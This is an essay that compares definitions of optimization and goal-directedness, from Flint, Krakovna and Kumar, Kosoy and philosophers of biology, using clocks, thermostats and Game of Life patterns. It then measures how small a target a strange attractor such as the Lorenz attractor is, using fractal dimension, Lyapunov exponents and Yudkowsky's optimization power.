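Flint's definition doesn't use the word "purpose" or require a final condition. A system qualifies if it moves into a small set of states and still does so after a disturbance. But *The ground of optimization* contradicts itself about a satellite in orbit. In the worked examples, Flint says the satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A later remark about limit cycles treats the whole loop as the target and gives a satellite in orbit as the example, which would make the satellite an optimizing system.

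The first verdict is correct. A limit cycle draws nearby trajectories back, whereas a push moves a satellite permanently to a neighbouring orbit. Treating the whole family of orbits as the target doesn't help, because the satellite would then always start inside the target, like the water in the capped bottle. A low satellite does return to a narrow range of heights if operators raise it whenever it sinks too far. The larger system of satellite and operators then has a target, because of the operators.

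A clock fits Flint's definition of optimization because its pendulum approaches the same swing from many starting points and, within limits, returns to it after being disturbed. In the worked example of Andronov's clock, where friction takes 10% of the pendulum's speed per cycle, a knock would stop the clock if it removed more than 56% of that speed just after the escapement pushes it. In Flint's terms, the clock is robust to changes in the pendulum's position and speed, but not to a bent anchor or a missing tooth.

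Another of Flint's measures, duality, is how far the part of a system that optimizes can be separated from the part it acts on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, while a tree can't be divided this way at all. In a clock, the weight and escapement push the pendulum, but the pendulum also times the pushes, so the separation is only rough. The clock is not retargetable in Flint's sense, because no microscopic change gives it a very different swing. Turning a nut under the bob adjusts the clock's rate, but this moves the target only slightly.

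### Oscillators in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) turns Flint's ideas into exact definitions for the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns never change, such as the block, a square of four live cells. A blinker, a row of three live cells, switches between horizontal and vertical. A glider travels diagonally across the grid. An eater destroys gliders that run into it and then returns to its original shape.

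In their definitions, a property P is a set of states of the board. A run of the game *achieves* P if the board is in P at some step, and *fixes* P if from some step onwards the board is always in P. A context c is a board into which one places a pattern p, and c(p) is the result. The pattern is then robust for P within a set of contexts C if

for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.

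The contexts take the place of disturbances. For example, to test whether a pattern survives a collision, one starts it on a board that already contains a glider heading towards it. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts in which the pattern is robust for P.

The difference between achieving and fixing a property matters most for cycles. A blinker repeatedly achieves the property "the row is horizontal" but never fixes it, and a clock's pendulum passes its lowest point twice per cycle without staying there. Krakovna and Kumar used achieving in their definition. They observed that the choice makes no difference for stable properties, which a board keeps once it has them, and that one can make any property stable by adding all the states its members lead to. For the blinker, this adds the vertical row, which completes the cycle. For a clock, it expands "at the lowest point,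 moving right at the usual speed" into the whole loop. A stable target for a clock therefore has to include the entire loop, as Flint's remark about limit cycles implies.

Krakovna and Kumar do not say outright whether an oscillator is an optimizing system. They give periodic patterns in the Game of Life as an example of robustness, since on an empty board such a pattern reaches every stage of its own cycle. A glider does too if one ignores its position, just as a walker's gait repeats only if one ignores the walker's location. But nothing on an empty board could disturb the pattern, so this is a very weak kind of robustness. When they compare Life patterns with Flint's examples, they pair the glider with the satellite and count neither as an optimizing system, because a deflected glider does not return to its path. They pair the eater with the ball in a valley and count both.

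A blinker also survives when a lone live cell is added far away, because that cell dies at the next step. Krakovna and Kumar noticed that this is true of every finite pattern, so counting it would make them all optimizing systems, which they considered uninteresting. An oscillator that absorbed incoming gliders and then resumed its cycle would be a better match for a clock.

They call a pattern retargetable for a set of properties if, for each property, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that property in the same contexts. One of their examples is a periodic machine, the glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders. Rotating the gun by a quarter turn changes which quarter of the board the gliders reach. The gun is retargetable in this sense when its surroundings contain only unchanging patterns that are out of its way. Its target is a glider in a particular place, and its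 cycle is the means of getting one there.

### Attractors as dull optimizers

In a review that accompanies *The ground of optimization*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that its definition is not especially new. Every state in a basin of attraction leads to the target, so a system still reaches the target after any disturbance that keeps it in the basin. The requirement that it do so despite disturbances is therefore redundant, and what remains is the standard idea of an attractor. Flint had also wondered whether the theory covers systems that converge in some dimensions but not others, and Kosoy replies that it routinely does. A clock is one such system, since it converges across its loop but not along it.

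Kosoy mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. On Kosoy's view, agency is optimization plus learning, and an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Ignoring learning groups the risks of AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. A pendulum clock doesn't learn. If its rod lengthens on a warm day, it runs slow until the rod cools. This is a reason not to call the clock an agent, but if agency is optimization plus learning, there can be optimization without learning, and the review doesn't rule out the clock as an example.

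Kosoy also prefers to score outcomes on a scale rather than sort them into successes and failures. Yudkowsky's optimization power does this by measuring, in bits, how unlikely an outcome at least as good would be by chance.

*Defining optimization*, maintained by the Dovetail research group, accepts that attractors are optimizers. It concedes that very simple systems with attractors are poor examples, because people care about optimization when it is unusual, surprising or impressive, but it prefers to count them and treat agents as the more interesting class. On this view, the clock and the ball in the valley are both optimizers, though less interesting than agents.

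The group also considers ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over all the available states and so cannot stay in a small target set forever. Since physical systems are often ergodic and still seem to optimize, the group suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. That fits a wound clock, which keeps swinging steadily only until the weight reaches the floor.

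### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology had faced the same difficulty decades earlier. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and later Ernest Nagel looked for features that goal-directed systems share, and two of these, persistence and plasticity, became standard. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as the tendency to return to a trajectory towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find such a trajectory from different starting points. A student shows persistence if she stops to greet a friend and then continues to class, and plasticity if she reaches the lecture hall both from her room and from the dining hall.

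The definition of persistence in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which sets out McShea's theory of goal-directedness, suits a clock even better, because it requires only a return to the trajectory, not a goal or an intention. A clock is persistent in this sense if the trajectory is just the path through state space, but not if it includes the timing, because a clock never makes up a delay.

These two features also apply to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, which hardly anyone would call goal-directed. Nagel therefore added a third condition, that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce its steam. Without the linkage between governor and engine,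 any engine speed could occur with any spread of the arms. A simple pendulum fails the condition because the law of gravity ties the bob's displacement to the force pulling it back. The wheel and pendulum of a clock would move independently without the escapement, so a clock meets the condition.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several readings of Nagel's condition and finds a counterexample to each. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature has two independent variables, and a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has two independent restoring forces, but neither seems more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. The reading that excludes variables linked only by laws of nature also fails, because the marble's return depends on the structure of the bowl, and smashing the bowl breaks the connection just as removing the governor does.

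Bedau concludes that a goal-directed system's behaviour must also benefit someone or something. A marble in a bowl could serve as a creature's organ of balance, or as an instrument for testing whether a table is stable. It would roll exactly as before but would now be part of a goal-directed system, because its behaviour did some good. On this view, a clock that someone relies on is part of such a system, but an identical mechanism that benefits nobody is not. Body clocks would qualify because they benefit the organism, and the competition experiments with cyanobacteria are good evidence that they do.

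Like Flint, Bedau mistakenly counts the regular swing of a frictionless pendulum among the equilibria that a system persistently returns to, but a push changes that swing permanently. A driven clock would have been a correct example, and a bigger problem for Nagel, because any reading of Nagel's condition that admits the governor also admits the clock.

Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure persistence by how much more often an entity moves towards its goal than chance would predict, and plasticity by how much the path lengthens as the starting point moves further away, compared with a direct route. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following heat. The measures require a stable goal outside the entity, so they don't apply directly to a clock, whose loop consists of its own motion.

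Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, set a stricter standard. The system must compensate for disturbances, initiate an action in relation to a goal, and end the action in a meaningful way, for example by recognising success or giving up. A clock does only the first. The last requirement brings back the final condition of 1943.

### Four cases

These criteria classify four simple systems differently. In the table, persistence and plasticity refer only to the path through state space, not to its timing.

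| System | Final condition (1943) | Flint's definition | Persistence and plasticity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless pendulum | no | no | no | no |
| Running clock | no | yes | yes | yes, if someone uses it |
| Clock that shows the wrong time | no | yes | yes | doubtful |
| House with an on-off thermostat | arguably | yes | yes | yes |

The frictionless pendulum fails because it has no attractor. The others need more explanation.

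A clock whose one-metre pendulum is a millimetre too long loses about 43 seconds a day. After a push, it returns to its slow swing as reliably as an accurate clock returns to the correct one, so Flint's definition treats the two alike and counts the slow swing as the slow clock's target. Bedau regards this as a flaw in theories that define goals by persistence and plasticity, because they imply that a defective system is directed to the wrong goal. It matters less for Flint, whose definition is not meant to say what a system is for.

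Showing the right time is not a target for either clock, because if someone moves the hands ten minutes back, nothing in the clock moves them forward again. The slow clock falls further behind until, after 1,000 days, it is exactly twelve hours late and its dial is correct for a moment. At that moment it has achieved the right time in Krakovna and Kumar's sense without fixing it. A stopped clock achieves the right time twice a day, while a clock that runs at the correct rate but is ten minutes slow never does. If an owner resets the slow clock every week, its error stays below about five minutes, so the clock and its owner together do have the right time as their target.

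A thermostat is the reverse case, because its cycling is a by-product. Suppose it turns the heating on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. With the heating off, the house drifts towards the outdoor temperature, and with it on, towards a temperature 30 degrees higher. In both cases the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e in ten hours. If it is 5 °C outside, the house takes

10 ln(15.5/14.5) = 0.67 hours,

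or 40 minutes, to warm by one degree, and another 40 to cool again. The result is a limit cycle with a period of 80 minutes. A house that starts at 12 °C with the heating on joins the cycle as soon as it has warmed to 19.5 °C.

The house's state consists of its temperature and whether the heating is on. Its limit cycle contains every temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, once with the heating on and once with it off. "Following this cycle" and "staying between 19.5 and 20.5 °C" therefore describe the same set of states, and a definition that treats a target as a set of states cannot distinguish them. Lee and McShea give a house with a thermostat as an example of goal-directed behaviour in a space of temperatures. But if the goal is exactly 20 °C, their measure shows no persistence inside the cycle, because the temperature is moving away from 20 °C about half the time. It shows a strong tendency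 towards the goal only when the temperature is outside that range.

The two descriptions differ when the weather changes. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, the house needs 120 minutes to warm up and 24 to cool, so the period rises from 80 to 144 minutes, but the average temperature stays within about a hundredth of a degree of 20 °C. A heater that ran steadily at the right power would keep the house at 20 °C with no cycle at all. A clock, by contrast, must cycle to be useful, and its period barely changes when its swing does. If a heavier weight widens the swing from 3 to 3.5 degrees, a 17% change, the period increases by only 0.006%, and the clock loses about five seconds a day.

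Krakovna and Kumar's concept of a minimal property can express this difference. The minimal property of a pattern is the smallest property for which it is robust across a given set of contexts. If the contexts include both warm and cold days, an 80-minute cycle is no longer a property that the house reliably achieves, but a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C still is. Identifying a target this way requires comparing the system's behaviour under different conditions, so observing a single cycle is not enough.

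### Does every system optimize for itself?

If a clock optimizes for its own swing, then anything may seem to optimize for whatever it happens to do. *Defining optimization* compares this objection to the argument that any series of choices maximizes some utility function. The Dovetail group doesn't think the objection is serious, but says that a good definition should clarify it.

Flint's definition requires a system to reach a small target from a larger basin of starting points, even when disturbed. A satellite's present orbit and a frictionless pendulum's present swing fail as targets because neither system returns to its earlier motion after a push. A target large enough to contain everything the system might do also fails because it is as big as the basin. A clock's swing qualifies because it is smaller than its basin and the clock returns to it after a push.

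A definition that doesn't limit the size of the target is vulnerable to the objection. In one of Krakovna and Kumar's examples, the target property is the set of all boards that contain a given pattern placed in some context. Every pattern achieves its own such property at the first step, in every context. They say that a system seems more like an optimizing system the smaller its target and the wider its range of contexts, but they leave open how to measure the target's size. Their candidates include the number of states in the property and the length of its shortest description.

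Flint's definition still admits more than Flint intended. According to *The ground of optimization*, billiard balls have no target set, because moving one ball changes the final arrangement. However, the balls always come to rest. If a state includes the balls' velocities as well as their positions, the states in which all 16 balls are at rest form a tiny part of the state space, since 32 of its 64 coordinates must be zero. The balls return to this set after a push. Their final arrangement differs each time, but so does the shape of a tree that has lost some branches, and Flint counts the tree as an optimizing system. To exclude the billiard balls, the definition would have to require that the target specify where they stop.

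The choice of description matters for clocks too, because a system that converges to one set also converges to every larger set that contains it. A clock that settles into a swing of 3 degrees also settles into the set of swings below 5 degrees. Taking the smallest set gives a unique answer, the loop itself. But the clock's owner would accept a wider loop with the same period, and would want to replace a clock that kept the same swing but ran an hour slow each day.

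## How small a target is a strange attractor?

Flint's definition requires a small target, but a strange attractor, a loop and a point all have zero volume. Comparing their sizes requires a finer measure of how much of the surrounding space each fills. The Lorenz model is a good test case because researchers have computed its properties to many digits.

### The Lorenz equations

In the equations, x stands for the strength of the overturning motion, y for the temperature difference and z for the distortion of the temperature profile. They change at the rates

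dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The 10 describes how easily motion spreads through the fluid compared with heat, and the 8/3 comes from the shape of the convection cells. The 28 is the strength of the heating, scaled so that convection starts at 1. Lorenz calculated that steady convection becomes unstable at 24.74 and chose a value slightly above that. At 28, the two steady states with convection are unstable and lie at x = y = ±8.49 and z = 27, and the system takes about 0.7 time units to circle one of them.

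The same kind of sum that gave the shrinkage for the pendulum is here −10 − 1 − 8/3 = −13.67, everywhere in the state space. A volume V(0) of states therefore shrinks as

V(t) = V(0) e^(−13.67t).

The exponent is in nats, the base-e units of information. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the volume shrinks by 19.7 bits per time unit, or halves 19.7 times. In a single circuit it falls to 0.00007 of its original size.

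### Lyapunov exponents

Volume shrinks overall, but lengths change very differently in different directions. As the system runs, a tiny ball of starting states on the attractor turns into an ellipsoid, long in one direction and thin in another. If the length of one of its axes changes on average as e^(λt), then λ is a Lyapunov exponent. A system has as many exponents as its state space has dimensions, and they add up to the rate at which volume changes.

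Sprott (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, computed 0.906, 0 and −14.57 for the Lorenz attractor. The sum is −13.67, as it should be.

The positive exponent means that two nearby states move apart, doubling their distance on average every 0.77 time units, or roughly once per circuit. The zero exponent applies along the direction of motion, where a small separation neither grows nor shrinks on average, as on a limit cycle. The negative exponent applies in the direction that crosses the attractor's surface, where distances shrink by a factor of about two million per time unit.

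Other attractors have different combinations of signs. At a stable fixed point, all the exponents are negative. A stable limit cycle has one zero exponent, for the direction along the loop, and the rest are negative. For the circular cycle with dr/dt = r(1 − r²), the exponents are 0 and −2. A torus with two independent oscillations has two zero exponents. A positive exponent on an attractor indicates chaos.

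### Why volume cannot rank targets

All of these attractors have zero volume, so a ratio of volumes cannot rank them by size. The rate at which volume shrinks cannot rank them either, because it measures how fast a system narrows down its possible states, not how large the remaining set is. A ball in a valley with friction of 0.1 per second loses only 0.14 bits of volume per second, yet it ends up at a single point. The Lorenz model loses volume quickly but ends up on something much larger than a point.

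### Optimization power

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined optimization power in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs two ingredients: an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and a way of measuring how much of the space of outcomes any group of them takes up. One finds the share of the space that is at least as good as the outcome achieved, and then

optimization power = log₂(1/share).

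If 1,024 outcomes are equally likely by chance, a process that reaches the best one has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, and one that reaches the fourth best has exerted 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of doing at least as well at random.

The crudest ordering that applies this to an attractor treats every state on the attractor as equally good and every other state as worse. This makes the attractor the target by definition, so the result measures how small the target is but doesn't show whether the system optimizes. The essay warns that if a coin always comes up heads, nothing is gained by adding that it wants to.

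Even with this ordering, the formula fails for a continuous state space. Every attractor that draws in a surrounding volume has a share of zero, so its optimization power is infinite.

### Counting cells

The infinity disappears if we ask only which small cell of the state space the system is in. The calculation below combines Yudkowsky's measure with the standard definition of fractal dimension and does not come from a published source.

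Take a cube-shaped region of an n-dimensional state space, rescaled so that its sides have length 1, and divide it into cells with sides of length ε. There are (1/ε)ⁿ cells. Let N(ε) be the number that contain some part of the attractor. A point occupies one cell. If ε is halved, a smooth curve passes through about twice as many cells as before, and a smooth surface through about four times as many. In general

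N(ε) ≈ C (1/ε)^D,

where D is the box-counting dimension and C is a constant. D is 0 for a point, 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface, and a fractal can have a value in between. The share of cells that the attractor occupies is N(ε) divided by (1/ε)ⁿ, so

optimization power ≈ (n − D) log₂(1/ε) − log₂ C.

The first term grows by n − D bits each time the cell size is halved. The second stays fixed and depends on the attractor's size and shape.

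### How Lorenz found the layers

The Lorenz attractor looks like two surfaces, one for each direction of overturning, that merge near the bottom. Lorenz realised that they only come extremely close, because two trajectories cannot merge. Each surface must then itself be a pair, because trajectories arrive on it from both sides. Following the pairs round another circuit gives four surfaces, then eight, and so on without end.

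Each layer corresponds to a different history of circuits around the two steady states. If 1 stands for a circuit around one steady state and 0 for a circuit around the other, the past circuits, listed from the most recent backward, form an endless string of digits that identifies the layer. There are as many layers as there are numbers between zero and one, but their total thickness is zero.

Viswanath (2004) was the first to compute these layers directly, in *The fractal property of the Lorenz attractor*. The first two surfaces are about 0.00003 apart, some five orders of magnitude less than the width of the attractor, and each further split is around 100,000 times finer. Ordinary simulation is too inaccurate to show even the first split, so Viswanath computed unstable closed loops within the attractor to 40 digits and used points on them to locate the layers. The smallest region he plotted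 was 35 orders of magnitude smaller than the attractor, and it still showed two separate lines.

### The Kaplan-Yorke formula

In 1979 James Kaplan and James Yorke proposed a way to calculate the dimension of a strange attractor from its Lyapunov exponents. The reasoning is easiest to follow for the Lorenz model.

Suppose a number of small cubes cover the attractor, and let the system run for a time t. Each cube becomes a slab. One side is longer by a factor of e^(0.906t), another is unchanged, and the third is thinner by a factor of e^(−14.57t). The slabs still cover the attractor, because the system carries the attractor onto itself. Now cover each slab with new cubes whose sides equal its thickness. The unchanged side needs e^(14.57t) of them, and the stretched side needs e^(14.57t) × e^(0.906t). So reducing the size of the cubes by a factor of e^(14.57t) multiplies their number by e^((2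 × 14.57 + 0.906)t). The dimension is the ratio of the two exponents:

D = (2 × 14.57 + 0.906) / 14.57 = 2 + 0.906/14.57 = 2.062.

MathWorld's *Kaplan-Yorke Dimension* gives the general rule. Put the exponents in descending order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let j be the largest number for which the first j of them have a sum of at least zero. If j is neither zero nor the full number of exponents, then

D = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|.

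For a fixed point, j and D are both 0. For a limit cycle, j is 1 and the sum is 0, so D is 1.

The Hénon map, another standard example, moves a point on a plane in separate steps:

next x = 1 + y − 1.4x²

next y = 0.3x.

Each step reduces areas to 30% of their size. Sprott computed exponents of 0.419 and −1.623 per step, which add up to the natural logarithm of 0.3. Here j is 1, and

D = 1 + 0.419/1.623 = 1.26.

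### Thirty bits, twenty bits and nine

The dimension lets us compare targets. At a resolution of ε = 1/1024, a three-dimensional region contains 2³⁰ cells, or about a billion. For now, we set the constant C to 1, which gives the following figures.

| Attractor | Dimension | Cells occupied | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 1 | 30 bits |
| Limit cycle | 1 | about 1,000 | 20 bits |
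| Torus | 2 | about 1 million | 10 bits |
| Lorenz attractor | 2.06 | about 1.6 million | 9.4 bits |

By this count, a system that converges to the Lorenz attractor ends up in one of 1.6 million cells out of a billion. That is a substantial narrowing, but the possible cells for a clock with a three-dimensional state space are about 1,500 times fewer, and those for a system that comes to rest are fewer by another factor of 1,000.

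The 9.4 bits also equal the fall in a patch's volume while its thin direction shrinks by a factor of 1,024. At a rate of 14.57, that takes 0.48 time units, which is less than one circuit, and the volume falls by 0.48 × 19.7 = 9.4 bits. The volume keeps falling at the same rate afterwards, but the patch is then thinner than a cell, so further shrinking adds no bits at this resolution.

The small difference between the Lorenz attractor and the torus should not be taken literally. Cells with sides of 1/1024 are far too coarse to separate layers whose spacing is about 1/100,000 of the attractor's width. At this resolution the attractor is effectively a surface, and its score is 10 bits minus the correction for the constant. The extra 0.06 in the dimension is an average over a very wide range of scales, and it means the number of visible layers doubles each time the resolution improves by a factor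 of about 70,000.

### Where the system spends its time

Box-counting treats all occupied cells alike, even if the system passes through one of them every few minutes and another once in a million years. The natural measure accounts for this difference by assigning to each part of the attractor the share of time that a typical trajectory spends there. The word "typical" excludes special cases, such as a Lorenz model that starts exactly at one of its steady states and stays there forever. Theiler (1990), in *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series*, notes that virtually all starting states give the same natural measure.

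Let Pᵢ be the natural measure of cell i. The average information needed to say which cell the system is in, for someone who already knows the attractor, is

I(ε) = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ.

The information dimension is the rate at which I(ε) grows per halving of ε, in the limit of very small cells. J. Doyne Farmer's *Information Dimension and the Probabilistic Structure of Chaos* (1982) applies this idea to chaotic attractors and explains that the dimension is a rough guide to how much one learns from an isolated measurement. An instrument that can distinguish 1,024 values of each variable yields about 10 × 2.06 = 20.6 bits about a Lorenz system that has settled on its attractor. Without knowledge of the attractor, the same reading would yield 30 bits. The difference is again 9.4 bits, which suggests that optimization power can also be read as the number of bits one learns about the system's state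 just from knowing that it has converged.

The information dimension never exceeds the box-counting dimension, and the two are equal if all the occupied cells are equally likely. They can also differ widely, as in one of Farmer's examples, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 into thirds and gives the middle third about 77% of the probability and the outer thirds equal shares of the rest. It then divides each third in the same proportions, and so on forever. Every part of the interval keeps some probability, so the box-counting dimension is 1. But each threefold improvement in resolution requires only 1 bit of information instead of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the information dimension is 1/1.58 = 0.63.

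A map that Yorke devised shows how a dynamical system produces such unevenness. It cuts a square into a thin horizontal strip and a thick one, stretches both to the full height of the square, squeezes each to a third of its width, and places them side by side with a gap between them. Each repetition leaves more and thinner vertical stripes. If the thin strip has a tenth of the square's height, a typical trajectory lands in it a tenth of the time, so the first two stripes get 10% and 90% of the visits. Visits within each stripe split in the same proportions.

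The box-counting dimension of this attractor is 1 + log 2/log 3 = 1.63, however uneven the strips are. The information dimension is 1 + 0.469/1.585 = 1.30, where 0.469 is the entropy, in bits, of a choice between options with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. At a resolution of 1/1024 in two dimensions, the attractor is a 3.7-bit target if one counts every cell it touches, but a 7.0-bit target if one weights the cells by how often the system visits them. A target that includes every state the system may visit is therefore about ten times larger, at this resolution, than the region where the system spends nearly all its time.

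For the Lorenz attractor, the choice of dimension hardly matters. Viswanath used 111,011 unstable closed loops to estimate its Hausdorff dimension, a stricter relative of the box-counting dimension, at 2.06272. The Kaplan-Yorke formula gives 2.06215. At a resolution of 1/1024, the difference amounts to less than a hundredth of a bit.

### What mathematicians have proved

The argument with cubes and slabs assumes that every cube is stretched and squeezed at the average rate, so it is not a proof. Real attractors stretch some regions more than others. In Yorke's map, for example, the average rate of stretching is 0.325 per step and the rate of squeezing is log 3, or 1.099, so the formula gives 1 + 0.325/1.099 = 1.30. This is the map's information dimension, but its box-counting dimension is much higher.

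According to MathWorld's *Kaplan-Yorke Conjecture*, the original 1979 conjecture concerned the box-counting dimension of two-dimensional maps, and a proof followed in 1982. Yorke's map is a counterexample to that version as worded, so any proof must concern either the information dimension or a narrower class of maps. A later version, that the formula generically gives a dimension based on probabilities, has been only partly verified, and many higher-dimensional cases are still open. In *The dimension of chaotic attractors*, Farmer, Ott and Yorke (1983) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the formula typically gives the dimension of the natural measure. They considered this dimension more important than the purely geometric one because it is easier to compute and more relevant to physics.

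The word "typically" is essential because the formula can fail for a system made of two unconnected parts. *Coupled skinny baker's maps and the Kaplan–Yorke conjecture* (2013) studies systems close to one such system. A simple exception is the Lorenz model combined with an unrelated quantity that decays at rate 1, such as the charge on a leaking capacitor. The exponents are now 0.906, 0, −1 and −14.57, so the formula gives a dimension of 2 + 0.906/1 = 2.91. But the charge decays to zero, so the attractor is still the Lorenz attractor, with a dimension of 2.06. The conjecture excludes such systems as untypical because almost any real connection between the two parts would remove the exception.

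Upper bounds on an attractor's dimension are better established. Hunt (1996) proved in *Maximum local Lyapunov dimension bounds the box dimension of chaotic attractors* that if a map shrinks k-dimensional volumes everywhere, any bounded, closed set that it carries onto itself has a box-counting dimension below k. The Lorenz model shrinks three-dimensional volumes everywhere, so its attractor's dimension is less than 3. The model's optimization power therefore grows without limit as the cells get smaller, whether or not the Kaplan-Yorke formula is correct.

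Viswanath has doubts about his figure for the Lorenz attractor. The formula he used treats each bundle of layers as equally thick along its whole length, but he found one gap about 80 times wider in one place than in another. He could not determine whether this matters, because checking would take more computing power than he had.

### Choosing the region

A figure of 9.4 bits means little unless the region and the resolution are also given. Doubling the width of the cube while keeping the cells the same size gives eight times as many cells, which adds 3 bits to the figure for every attractor in three dimensions. Almost every state of the Lorenz model leads to the attractor, however extreme it is, so the basin has infinite volume and whoever computes the figure has to choose where the region ends.

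The number of variables matters even more. Lorenz took his three equations from a larger set by Barry Saltzman, in which all but three of the variables sometimes died away to zero. Including one of these extra variables adds a dimension to the state space but not to the attractor, so the score rises by 10 bits at a resolution of 1/1024, even though the motion is the same. A real fluid has a velocity and a temperature at every point, so its state space is infinite-dimensional and its score is infinite at any resolution.

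One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly objected that the measure seems to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. The objection is fair for absolute scores, but it doesn't apply to differences between attractors in the same space, because a wider region or an extra decaying variable adds the same number of bits to each score. For example, the Lorenz attractor scores 20.6 bits less than a point whether or not Saltzman's other variables are included.

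Comparisons between different spaces are unreliable for the same reason. At 1/1024 the Hénon attractor scores 7.4 bits, less than the Lorenz attractor, even though its dimension is much lower. The space it lies in has only two dimensions, so there is less to narrow down.

### Long cycles and tiny strange attractors

An attractor's dimension describes how fast the number of cells it occupies grows as the cells get smaller. The number it occupies at a given resolution also depends on the constant C, which can have a larger effect than the dimension.

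A circular cycle as wide as the region and parallel to one of its faces passes through about 4/ε cells, so C is 4 and the score at ε = 1/1024 falls from 20 to 18 bits. If the cycle made 500 circuits before closing, passing through different cells each time, it would occupy about two million cells and score only 9 bits, slightly less than the Lorenz attractor. Such long loops exist. One of Viswanath's unstable loops makes 240 circuits before it repeats, and he used it to illustrate the Lorenz attractor's overall shape. The loop has dimension 1, but its score would reflect that only at a much finer resolution.

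Conversely, a strange attractor can be tiny. If an attractor with the Lorenz shape were only a thirty-second as wide as the region, its score at the same resolution would be

30 − 2.06 × log₂(1024/32) = 19.7 bits,

which is better than the wide circular cycle. At a thousandth of the region's width, it would fit into a cell or two and be practically indistinguishable from a fixed point. A machine that trembles chaotically within a thousandth of its range has hit a smaller target than one that swings regularly from end to end. Chaos alone does not make a target large.

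### Noise sets a limit

Yudkowsky's measure becomes infinite for an ideal attractor because an ideal attractor has no thickness. In a real system, noise gives it some thickness. Farmer distinguishes noise in the measurement, which only blurs the observer's view, from noise that disturbs the system itself. The second kind keeps pushing the system slightly off the attractor, so its states form a cloud around the attractor. Measurements finer than the width of the cloud pick up the disturbances instead of the attractor, and the fractal structure at those scales is gone.

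Very little noise is enough to hide the Lorenz attractor's fractal structure. Disturbances that spread the state by one part in 10,000 of the attractor's width would already blur the first pair of layers into one, leaving a slightly thickened surface on which the motion is still chaotic.

Noise also makes the choice of ε less arbitrary. Once the cells are smaller than the cloud's thickness, halving their width increases the number of occupied cells and the total number of cells by the same factor, so the score stops rising. If the noise spreads the state by about a thousandth of the region's width, the scores level off near the figures in the table: 30 bits for a fixed point, 20 for a cycle and between 9 and 10 for the Lorenz attractor. Less noise makes each of these targets smaller.

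### Estimating dimension from measurements

When a system's equations are unknown, researchers have to estimate the attractor's dimension D from recordings, often of a single quantity. They usually start by rebuilding a state space, plotting each value against several earlier ones. Theiler explains that using more than 2D + 1 values for each state almost always reproduces the attractor's structure, and that more than D is normally enough to get its dimension right. But the delay between the values has to be well chosen. If the values span too long a time, they become unrelated and the estimate comes out too high. If the span is too short, they are almost equal and the attractor looks like a diagonal line.

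Counting the occupied cells takes a great deal of data. Visiting each one once at a scale of 1/1024 takes at least 1.6 million points for an attractor with a dimension of 2.06. For a dimension of 5 it takes 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion, which would take an instrument some 36,000 years to record at one point per millisecond. Farmer thought in 1982 that the amount of data was prohibitive above a dimension of about three. A method by Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia needs less data because it counts the pairs of points within a given distance of each other. A thousand points form about half a million pairs, so the method can probe much smaller distances than counting cells can. Theiler still described the practice as "something of an art", with no agreement on what makes an estimate reliable.

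If the equations are known, computing the Lyapunov exponents is far easier, and Farmer reported results for attractors with dimensions as high as twenty. Even then the dimension can be uncertain. Bakri and Verhulst (2025), in *A note on the Kaplan-Yorke dimension*, started the Lorenz model from 100 states and got a dimension very close to 2.062 each time. When they linked another chaotic system to an oscillator and started the combination from 75 states, the results ranged from 2.215 to 2.250, apart from some outliers. Running the calculation ten times longer did not narrow the range. At a resolution of 1/1024, that spread amounts to about a third of a bit.

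## How can the destination be predictable when the path is not?

On a strange attractor, a small error in measuring the system's state grows until the forecast is useless. The error does not change the attractor or the share of time the system spends in each part of it, so both remain predictable.

### How far ahead a forecast reaches

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if states that start arbitrarily close together can end up far apart. On a strange attractor, the gap grows on average at the rate of the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, so an error of size δ becomes δe^(λt) after a time t. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches a tolerance Δ, it lasts for

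T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

In the Lorenz model, the largest Lyapunov exponent λ is 0.906. If the tolerance is the width of the attractor, a starting error of a millionth of that width takes ln(10⁶)/0.906 = 15.2 time units, or about 20 circuits, to reach it. A starting error of a trillionth takes only 30.5 time units. Each extra correct decimal digit in the starting point adds 2.5 time units, so a forecast for 100 time units ahead needs about 39 digits.

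A clock is much easier to forecast than the Lorenz system. If a clock runs at slightly the wrong rate, its error grows in proportion to time, so measuring the rate a million times more accurately makes the forecast last a million times longer. The same improvement in accuracy only doubles how long the Lorenz forecast lasts.

The Lyapunov exponent is an average over the whole attractor. Errors grow faster than the average rate in some places and shrink for a while in others, so how far ahead the path can be predicted depends on where the system starts.

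### Chaotic equations can be well posed

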